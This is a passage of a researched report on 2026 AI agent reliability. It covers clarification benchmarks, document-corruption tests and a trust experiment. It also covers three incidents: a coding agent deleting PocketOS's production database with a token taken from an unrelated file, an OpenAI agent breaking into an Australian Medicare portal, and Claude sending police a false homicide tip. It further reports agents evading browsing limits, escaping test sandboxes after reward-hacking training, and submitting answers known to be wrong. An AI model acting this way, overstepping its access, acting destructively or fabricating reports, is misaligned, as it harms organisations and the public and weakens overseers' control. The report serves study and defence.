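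The best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, met 38.78% of the requirements, weighted by difficulty. It met 53.66% for the rambling user and 26.54% for the terse one, and every other model also did worse with the terse user, so missing information was a bigger obstacle than irrelevant information. Agents often filled the gaps with elements nobody had requested, which appeared in 62.4% of Qwen3.6-Plus's sites. The scores are somewhat harsh, since a real user who doesn't mention a colour may be happy with any sensible choice. GPT-4.1-mini asked the most questions and added unrequested elements to only 23.5% of its sites, but it met 29.39% of the requirements.

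### Whether models can learn when to ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured whether agents notice when they lack information that they can't supply themselves. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each. One task, for example, is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of racing data, with no definition of "quick". Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing or unclear facts.

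The models solved 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when the researchers supplied every fact at the start, compared with 4–24% when the models had to decide what to ask. Some models noticed a problem but continued anyway. In 8 of 20 database failures where Claude Opus 4.6 had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

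Newer models do far better. On the December 2026 leaderboard of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.33% and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32%, compared with 4.33% for GPT-5.3 Codex. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the paper, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% there and scores 38.33% on the leaderboard. Still, the spread on the leaderboard is large enough to show that poor judgement about asking isn't a fixed limit of language models.

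The test makes the decision easier than it often is at work. The agents' standing instructions tell them that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't resolve. The gaps also have exact answers, whereas everyday users often leave out preferences they haven't put into words.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied requests closer to everyday ones. It tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 website tasks such as booking a stay or sending an email. The agents met 68.9% of the requirements when they received the original instructions, but 44.1% when simulated users put the same tasks in their own words. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't improve its score on the reworded tasks, which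 went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

Better questions would solve only part of that problem. In 59.9% of the cases where rewording lowered the score, the agent had used what the user said and still got something wrong. Requirements the user never mentioned accounted for the whole loss in only 17.1%. Another 11.2% weren't really errors, because the user had asked the agent to stop for a review and the scoring program counted the task as unfinished.

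Training models directly on when to ask has produced clear gains. Trinh and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, they added the share of gaps the model had found to its score. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, although the researchers tested only 30 new tasks of each type. In *CLEAT* (2026), a trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions together, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time.

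Training can also produce an agent that stops asking too soon. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests whether a model can find out which object a user means. Before training, the model was right 78.2% of the time, slightly less than a version that never asked (79.2%). Most of its questions offered help, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. One training run raised its score greatly, but the model learned to answer after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three.

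Other researchers change the procedure around the model. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that a system with a separate agent to look for uncertainty beat a single agent's 61.20% and asked fewer questions on simple tasks. The method in *CONTRA* (2026) has a coding agent write programs for the different answers a user might give to a question, and keeps the question only if those programs behave differently. It chose questions more accurately than earlier methods with all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5.

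### What too many questions cost

An agent that asked about everything would rarely guess, but it would save the user little work. Trinh and colleagues therefore score questions on two measures. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that address a gap. They combine the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that asks 50 questions and addresses four of five gaps, with one question for each, has 80% recall but only 8% precision, for a combined score of 14.5%.

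Extra questions also often fail to improve the work. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask questions matched GPT-5's results on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions increased, because the answers brought irrelevant or unusable information into the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports a similar pattern in airline and retail tasks, where some clarification raised success but too much was counterproductive. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, far more often than Claude, but succeeded in 3% of them, compared with 11% for Claude.

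Questions can cause more delay when one person supervises several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one manager's attention, so a question from one agent can leave another waiting. An agent can sometimes avoid interrupting the manager by searching old records for the missing fact or by doing work that doesn't depend on the answer. But agents with more of this independent work may ask sooner because they can keep busy while they wait, which increases the demands on the manager.

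## Three incidents of 2026 in which agents acted on real systems

When an agent in UnderSpecBench deleted the wrong branch, it damaged only an isolated test machine. In 2026, agents made comparable errors on the real systems of a software firm, an Australian government agency and an American police department. The software firm was using an agent for its own work. The agents that reached the agency's and the police department's systems were carrying out tasks for the AI companies that had built them, so neither organization had any part in the decision to use them.

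### A deleted database at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. The agent came with the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials. According to *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a press report in the AI Incident Database, it tried to fix the problem without asking for help, by deleting a storage volume (a kind of virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one delete command, and the deletion took nine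 seconds.

An access token works like a password for programs. PocketOS had created this one to manage web addresses, but Railway's tokens allowed every operation, including permanent deletion. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation or checking whether it was meant for the test system. Railway also kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so the same command erased them. The newest copy PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

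The loss was obvious almost at once because rental firms couldn't work without the data. PocketOS went back to the old copy and began rebuilding reservations by hand from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't confirm that recovery was possible. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway then restored the data from disaster backups at another site, so early stories that describe a permanent loss are out of date. The known harm is more than a day of disruption and a lot of manual work.

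Most public information about the incident comes from Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, who published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. He blamed Railway and Cursor, whose advertised protections against destructive commands hadn't worked. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Crane had to answer to his own customers, and PocketOS had made mistakes too. It had left the token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* notes that PocketOS hadn't realised how much access the token gave.

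All four parties contributed, but their failures aren't equally easy to fix. A token limited to web addresses would have blocked the command whatever the agent did, while a better model would only make such a command less likely. A confirmation step would have helped only if it had gone to a person, since an agent can confirm its own commands.

### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands without the user's approval. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane called this a written confession. The Verge advised readers to be cautious about details that came from the chatbot.

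Anyone with the log can check whether the rule cited in the confession was in the agent's instructions and whether the command broke it. The statement about guessing can't be checked this way because it concerns why the model issued the command. The model wrote it afterwards, when its input included the deletion and a demand for an explanation. An apologetic list of broken rules is a plausible continuation of that text, whatever produced the command. As with an agent's closing message, nothing ensures that the explanation is accurate. It may still be right, since an agent that had checked the volume would probably have found out what was on it.

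Better evidence comes from putting a model in the same situation many times, changing one detail and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company used this method on other incidents and also inspected the model's internal state directly. For PocketOS, a tester could label the volume "production" and count how often the agent still deletes it. The mistaken guess would be a good explanation if the agent nearly always stopped, but the model's willingness to use any available means would matter more if it carried on.

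### An Australian health statistics portal

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament in November.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it moved to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal offers summary figures to anyone, without an account. The agent found a weakness in the portal's public reporting page that let it run instructions on the server. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small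 test file. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model reached four Australian government systems that month.

The breach was possible because of the weakness in the portal and because OpenAI gave an agent with reduced safeguards access to the live internet. Neither organisation noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It began the review after another of its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, in July.

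OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to learn of the breach and another four to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI's email of 10 September went to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

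OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept any access. The government also saw no sign that the agent had opened personal records. The known consequences are the investigation, a taskforce and a review by government agencies. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

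Most of what is known about the agent's actions comes from OpenAI, which holds the transcripts. Albanese said in September that the agent had written files to a server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted at the time that OpenAI's published statement didn't support this. But OpenAI's private email to Services Australia, which became public later, mentions the test file.

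### A false tip about a murder

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The company told it not to log in, open accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". The instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

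On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page that described a real unsolved murder and had a form for tips. It submitted a statement that began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

A ban on destructive submissions requires the model to judge which submissions are destructive, and a model that treats the exercise as practice can classify invented text in a web form as harmless. A ban on submitting any form would have required less judgment. The test also ran on live websites, and no person or program checked the forms before the agent sent them.

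The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody read it. Anthropic found the tip in its own records on 28 September, 72 days later. The company had been reviewing old test transcripts since July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving the tasks it considered less risky for last, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic shut down the test the day it found the tip but didn't tell the police until 7 October. It said it told them as soon as it finished its technical review. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

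No investigator spent time on the tip. The police and Anthropic agree on the main facts but disagree about how serious they are. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Novaknown objects that a police spam filter, not anything Anthropic had built, kept the impact small. Anthropic also said that Claude seemed only to have been producing example content. That may well be true, but nothing in the first-person statement the police received marked it as an example.

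The same Anthropic report describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. The company attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports the same explanation. It fits the link-shortening case but not the police tip, where Claude had faced no obstacle and no rule against submitting forms.

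In a related test, Claude was told to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted them, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. Novaknown, relaying other press reports, writes that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them.

### Misreading a task or knowingly exceeding it

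Two of these agents took actions nobody had asked for while trying to finish a task, and the third invented a task that nobody would have approved. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, and Barath Raghavan propose the term "Genie coefficient" for what the three share, the gap between people's words and their meaning. They compare agents to the genies of folklore, who grant a wish as worded and not as meant. An agent told to save money on a phone plan, for example, might cancel the plan.

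The coefficient is a proposal that so far has no formula or test. Schneier and Raghavan write that no benchmark scores whether a system does what its user meant. UnderSpecBench measures part of this by recording whether an agent picks the object the user had in mind. A single number would also not distinguish agents that don't understand what the user wants from agents that understand and go ahead anyway. Clearer instructions would mainly help the first group.

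METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to isolate the second group in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), which lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case on a four-level scale for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and another for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. The levels are based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five cases involve some overreach and some deception. In five, the agent did things that could have fooled a user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

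By this standard, the Medicare case looks most like knowing overreach. The agent had already failed to get restricted data from one agency, and a request to research medical spending doesn't plausibly include running commands on a government server. But the evidence is indirect, because the public record describes the agent's actions, not its reasoning.

The PocketOS incident is harder to classify. The agent probably deleted production data because it was mistaken about what the volume contained, but using a token from an unrelated file and ignoring a rule about approval would have been oversteps whichever system the volume belonged to. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry written by AI for the organisation's incident monitor, says that the agent misinterpreted a routine task, a description that leaves out the rule and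 the token. The Philadelphia tip is the closest of the three to a pure misreading. Although it contained an invented witness, it would probably score low for deception on METR's scale, because the scale concerns hiding things from overseers and the model hid nothing from Anthropic.

Judging what an agent knew is difficult, and many public descriptions of incidents give few details. METR uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the fine scoring within each level. The scores are more useful for sorting cases by the oversight they would have required than for establishing what happened inside a model.

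Anthropic has some evidence about why agents knowingly exceed a task. Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. If a task is broken or easy to cheat on, training rewards cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks and then placed it in simulated security tests, where it broke out of its simulated enclosure and attacked other organisations' simulated systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of the company's public models. Flawed training can therefore produce this behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't claim that flawed training is the only cause.

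### Why a list of incidents can't give a rate

Incident lists count failures but not the occasions on which a failure could have happened, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. No one has published how many agents had access to a powerful token on 24 April and did not use it. Without that number, the PocketOS incident shows that such a deletion can happen, but not whether it happens once in a thousand tasks or once in a hundred million.

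The count of failures is also incomplete, and it depends on who looks for them. The PocketOS incident became known because the damage was obvious and the founder wrote about it. The other two became known because the companies searched their old records and told the organisations affected. A company that doesn't search its records won't find such incidents to report. Of METR's 44 cases, 21 come from safety documents that Anthropic published with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. That difference reflects the companies' publishing habits more than whose agents behave worse. METR also identified more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests, but included only the 18 incidents it found most interesting.

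Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) mentions six OpenAI disclosures in September and reports that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The number rose in the autumn because OpenAI published more about the spring and summer, so the growing list doesn't necessarily mean that agents are getting worse.

Even with complete records, the rate depends on which runs a company counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three break-ins, and a later check of transcripts it had missed found a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds, of which an automatic filter flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found the same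 four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

| Runs counted | Number of runs | Incidents | Rate |
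|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search of security tests | about 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged in the wider search | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The last two rows describe the same four incidents, but their rates differ by a factor of about 50. Most of the 481 million runs probably gave the model little opportunity to reach an outside system, so including them makes the rate look reassuringly low. The AISI figure has a clear denominator, but it applies to one model on a hacking exercise without its normal safeguards. None of these numbers can be used to estimate the risk for an office that asks an agent to tidy its files. The coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied are closer to ordinary work, with about one case of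 hard-to-reverse damage per 1,900 sessions.

### What changed afterwards

Railway patched its safeguards after the PocketOS deletion, according to the AI Incident Database. The press report in the database recommends tokens limited to particular operations, backups stored apart from live data, and human confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. It also warns against relying only on written instructions, because a model may ignore them. Its recommendations are ordinary security practice, and most would also protect a company from a careless employee.

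OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings with Australia sooner. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said Altman didn't mention the breach. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

Anthropic had changed its security testing by 31 August, after the break-ins but before it found the Philadelphia tip. It introduced a program that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before the command runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing the test environment. In the break-ins, Claude had been told that it had no internet access when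 it did, which may have led it to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

These measures concentrated on security tests, where Anthropic expected the most danger, but the false tip came from an ordinary browsing task. The company admitted in August that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. During training, human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed practice tasks as false alarms. In October Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It also said it was changing how it trains Claude.

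The Philadelphia police wanted companies to prevent false submissions to law enforcement, so faster notice would not have met their demand. Reporting may at least become less voluntary, since the White House now requires AI companies to report security incidents, according to the headline of Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

Anthropic believes clearer limits on targets and actions might have prevented some of its failures, according to a Korean summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), but it acknowledges that customers give agents vague tasks every day. A testing team can rewrite its prompts after an incident, but a business that uses an agent for routine work may not find out which limit it forgot to state until the agent crosses it.

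## How documents change when a model edits them twenty times

PocketOS noticed its missing database almost at once because its customers couldn't work, but a wrong figure in a ledger can go unnoticed for months. If the owner keeps asking a model to edit the file, each new edit starts with any errors left by earlier ones. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how such errors build up in documents edited by 19 language models.

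The three Microsoft researchers built DELEGATE-52, a set of 310 work environments in 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy and music notation. Each environment contains a real document from the internet, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, roughly the length of 1,500 to 3,700 words of ordinary English.

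### One round trip through an accounting ledger

Grading an edited document usually requires an expert to prepare the correct result first. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with its inverse, so a perfect model would restore the original document.

One of the documents is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first has to split the ledger into one file for each category of expense. A new session, with no memory of the first, then has to merge those files into a single ledger in date order. If the model copies a $40 payment as $400 during the split, the second session will almost certainly carry the wrong amount into the merged ledger, because it has never seen the original.

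A program then compares the merged ledger with the original. Each field has its own scoring rules, which ignore differences that don't change the meaning. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of a recipe's score and tips for 20%. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that exactly a quarter of the words are wrong or missing.

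The main test chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Other tasks for the ledger include converting the amounts to euros and splitting the entries by recipient. If a document has fewer than ten tasks, the model repeats them in a different order.

A model could get a perfect score by returning every file unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. GPT-5.4 judged that the models had attempted all or part of the task in 93.8% of the steps, so most of the low scores reflect failed attempts.

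### How much content the models lost

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. The table shows the scores of six models. Its last column gives the share of runs with at least one severe failure, which Laban and colleagues define as a round trip that lowers the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
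|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

Short tests poorly predicted how models performed on long tasks. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20.

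The researchers call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) were ready. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. A programmer's good experience with a model is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle an earnings statement.

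Results also varied widely between runs of the same model, which the average scores don't show. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, severe failures accounted for 86% of the points lost. They lowered scores by an average of 19.2 points across all runs, but only 38.1% of runs had any, so an affected run lost about 50 points to them (19.2 / 0.381). Smaller drops added up to an average of only 3 points per run. Most of the model's documents thus survived nearly intact while a minority lost about half their content, and few scored near the average of 80.9%. Someone who finds the first few edits flawless could easily miss a later one that ruins the file.

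The better models had fewer severe failures, and had them later. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting, merging or classifying its contents, tended to go worse than local changes, although the correlations were weak and came from one model, GPT-5.2. The ledger task involves all three operations.

### Longer files, irrelevant files and tools

Longer documents degraded more, and the gap widened with each interaction. In a separate test with documents from five fields, GPT-5.4's scores after two interactions were 97.3% on files of 1,000 tokens and 90.1% on files of 10,000 tokens. After 20 interactions, they were 91.4% and 59.9%. Many office documents are longer than 10,000 tokens.

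Irrelevant files had a smaller effect, which also grew with the number of interactions. The ledger, for example, came with the organisation's expense policy and a list of its accounts. Removing such files raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20.

In the main test, the models had to write out every changed file in full, so they could damage passages that the edit shouldn't touch. Tools could in principle reduce this risk, so the researchers gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading, writing and deleting files and running Python programs. All four did worse with the tools, losing an average of 6 more points by the end. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% with them, compared with 71.5% without.

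Laban and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models did worse with tools. The models had to process two to five times as much text as before. They also often rewrote whole files anyway, since few of the tasks could be done by a short program alone. GPT-5.4 relied on code more than the older GPT-4.1 did, and its performance dropped less with tools, so models that use the same tools better might eventually benefit from them.

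### Why multiplying success rates gives the wrong answer

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of a document's content over ten round trips of editing than its first round trip would predict. It kept 96.8% in the first, and losing the same proportion each time would leave 0.968^10, or about 72%, but it scored 80.9%. The prediction uses a common way to estimate the reliability of a long task, which is to raise the success rate of one step to the power of the number of steps. The earlier estimate for a coding session of 59 tool calls used the same formula.

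The next table makes the same prediction for other models, using each model's score after its first round trip.

| Model | Predicted after 10 interactions | Measured | Predicted after 20 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 86.6% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 79.5% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 79.4% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 73.3% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 62.1% | 41% | 48.3% |

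After 20 interactions, all five models scored higher than the formula predicted, though GPT-5 was slightly below its prediction after 10. The formula's error grows with the number of interactions. When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 still scored 58.7%, while the formula predicts about 5%. The model's score was still falling, but more slowly than at the start.

One reason is that the formula assumes the same rate of loss for every document. Suppose that 90 of 100 documents are easy and lose nothing, while the other ten lose 32% of their remaining content in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten, the easy documents are intact and the others are almost destroyed, so the average is about 90%. If all 100 documents had lost 3.2% each time, the average would be 72%. These numbers are invented, but they show that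 a first-round average can't determine the final score.

The formula also assumes that later steps are as risky as earlier ones, but many later steps in this test repeated earlier tasks. To check the effect of repetition, the researchers had GPT-5.4 do the same edit and its inverse ten times. It finished with 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when it rotated through different edits of the same documents. Laban and colleagues expect the main test would have shown larger losses if every document had come with ten different tasks.

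If someone's requests keep changing, the true loss may therefore be closer to the formula's prediction than the measured scores are. Someone who repeats one routine edit may lose less than the main test suggests. In either case, the formula is a rough guess that needs checking against long runs.

It has the same weakness when used to predict the chance of a failure instead of the amount of content lost. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a severe failure in 6.5% of first round trips. If the risk had been the same and independent each time, 49% of runs would have had at least one severe failure after ten round trips (1 − 0.935^10), but only 38.1% did. The earlier estimate of a 45% chance of at least one error in a coding session also assumes that errors are independent. If errors cluster in difficult sessions, fewer sessions will contain an error, but those that do will tend to contain several.

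### How far the test resembles office work

Few people ask a model to split a ledger and then merge it again, since they could just reopen the old copy. The score covers both edits, so it can't show which one went wrong. A model might split the ledger perfectly and fail only at the merge, which would lower its score even though a user who wanted just the split would have no complaint. The score can also be too high, since a sloppy edit may be easy to reverse. GPT-5.4 judged that the models had carried out only part of the instruction in 16.7% of the steps it reviewed.

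The method also excludes work with no exact inverse, such as improving a report's style. The instructions were precise, so the models avoided the guessing that caused so many errors in UnderSpecBench. But nobody looked at the files between steps, whereas the developers in the coding logs often corrected their agents. A user who catches a severe failure at step three can go back to the copy from step two.

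The research drew enough attention that Microsoft published a clarification. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of delegation with little human checking. It measures whether content survives, not whether the model completed the task or satisfied the user. The test used a simplified set of tools, and according to the clarification, commercial products can reduce the losses with automatic checks and field-specific tools.

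The clarification doesn't withdraw any results. It gives a loss of roughly 19–34% for strong models, the same range as the five best models in the paper, and an average loss of less than 1% for Python. It gives no figures for how much the extra checks in commercial products help. Microsoft sells AI tools for office work, so it has an interest in the answer and the means to measure it.

Other tests suggest that the problem extends beyond this simple set-up. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word documents. Many struggled with single operations, and even the best system scored lower when it had to combine several edits in one document. In *DocOps* (2026), agents edited files in their original formats and did substantially worse when they had to track more steps and preserve more of the file's structure. Both tests used controlled tasks, so they don't give error rates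 for ordinary office work either.

There appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for models released since April 2026. The latest OpenAI model in the test, from March 2026, scored 71.5%, compared with 14.7% for a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Newer models probably lose less content, but the published results don't show how much less.

### Why altered text is harder to find than missing text

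Weaker models mostly left content out, while better ones more often got it wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by counting the elements in a document, such as ledger entries, before and after a round trip. If a ledger of 200 entries comes back with 190 and a score of 80%, the missing entries account for 5 of the 20 points lost, and the researchers attribute the other 15 to content that is present but wrong.

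By this measure, missing content caused 70–73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The count can miss lost content, because it stays the same when a model drops one real entry and invents another. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, the difference between models was smaller, with missing content making up 43% of the failures for GPT-4o and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6.

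A wrong amount is harder to notice than a missing section, which makes the file shorter and may leave a gap in the numbering or a reference that leads nowhere. The wrong amount is in the right column and format, among correct ones, so to find it the reader has to compare the entry with the original or know what it should be. Software that highlights changes helps with small edits, but after the ledger has been split by category, almost every line has moved for a legitimate reason, so the few wrong lines don't stand out.

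Asking a second model to check the result is also unreliable. The researchers had GPT-5.4 rate how well edited documents preserved the meaning of the originals. For documents still about as long as the original, its ratings correlated at only 0.474 with the scores from the specialised programs. Models used as judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked similar to the original but contained serious errors.

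An edit can also erase someone else's work even when every sentence in it is correct. *RevGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to change a paper's title. Before it finishes, a co-author rewrites another passage in the same file. The agent then saves its older copy with the new title, which erases the co-author's changes. The file still compiles and the title is correct, so the person who requested the change sees what she expected.

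*RevGuard* proposes tying each edit to a particular version of the file and to fixed limits on what the agent may change. That can stop an agent from overwriting newer work or changing an unrelated file, but it might not stop a wrong figure inside the permitted section. For the ledger, a bookkeeper could compare the number of entries and the total spending before and after the split. Those checks would catch most missing payments and wrong amounts, but not a payment recorded under the wrong person's name.

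## Whether people learn to distrust an assistant that is always wrong

A bookkeeper who never finds a model's wrong entries has no reason to trust the model less. But people who do see signs of trouble might become more careful, which would limit the harm a bad system can do. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this by giving some participants an AI assistant that was wrong every time (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026).

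### Four experiments on 30 questions

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question described a sourdough starter that doubled in size every day and filled its jar on day 10, and asked when the jar was half full. The options were day 5 and day 9 (the right answer). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

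The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Adviser | Feedback | Last question |
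|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | Yes | One they were unsure about |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | No | One they were unsure about |
| 3 | 420 students | AI conversation or one-line hint | For about half, at random | The one they were most confidently right about |
| 4 | 386 adults recruited online | GPT-5 or another participant | Yes | One they were sure about, rightly or wrongly |

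The next table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer on the last question.

| Experiment and adviser | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
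| 4: AI, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
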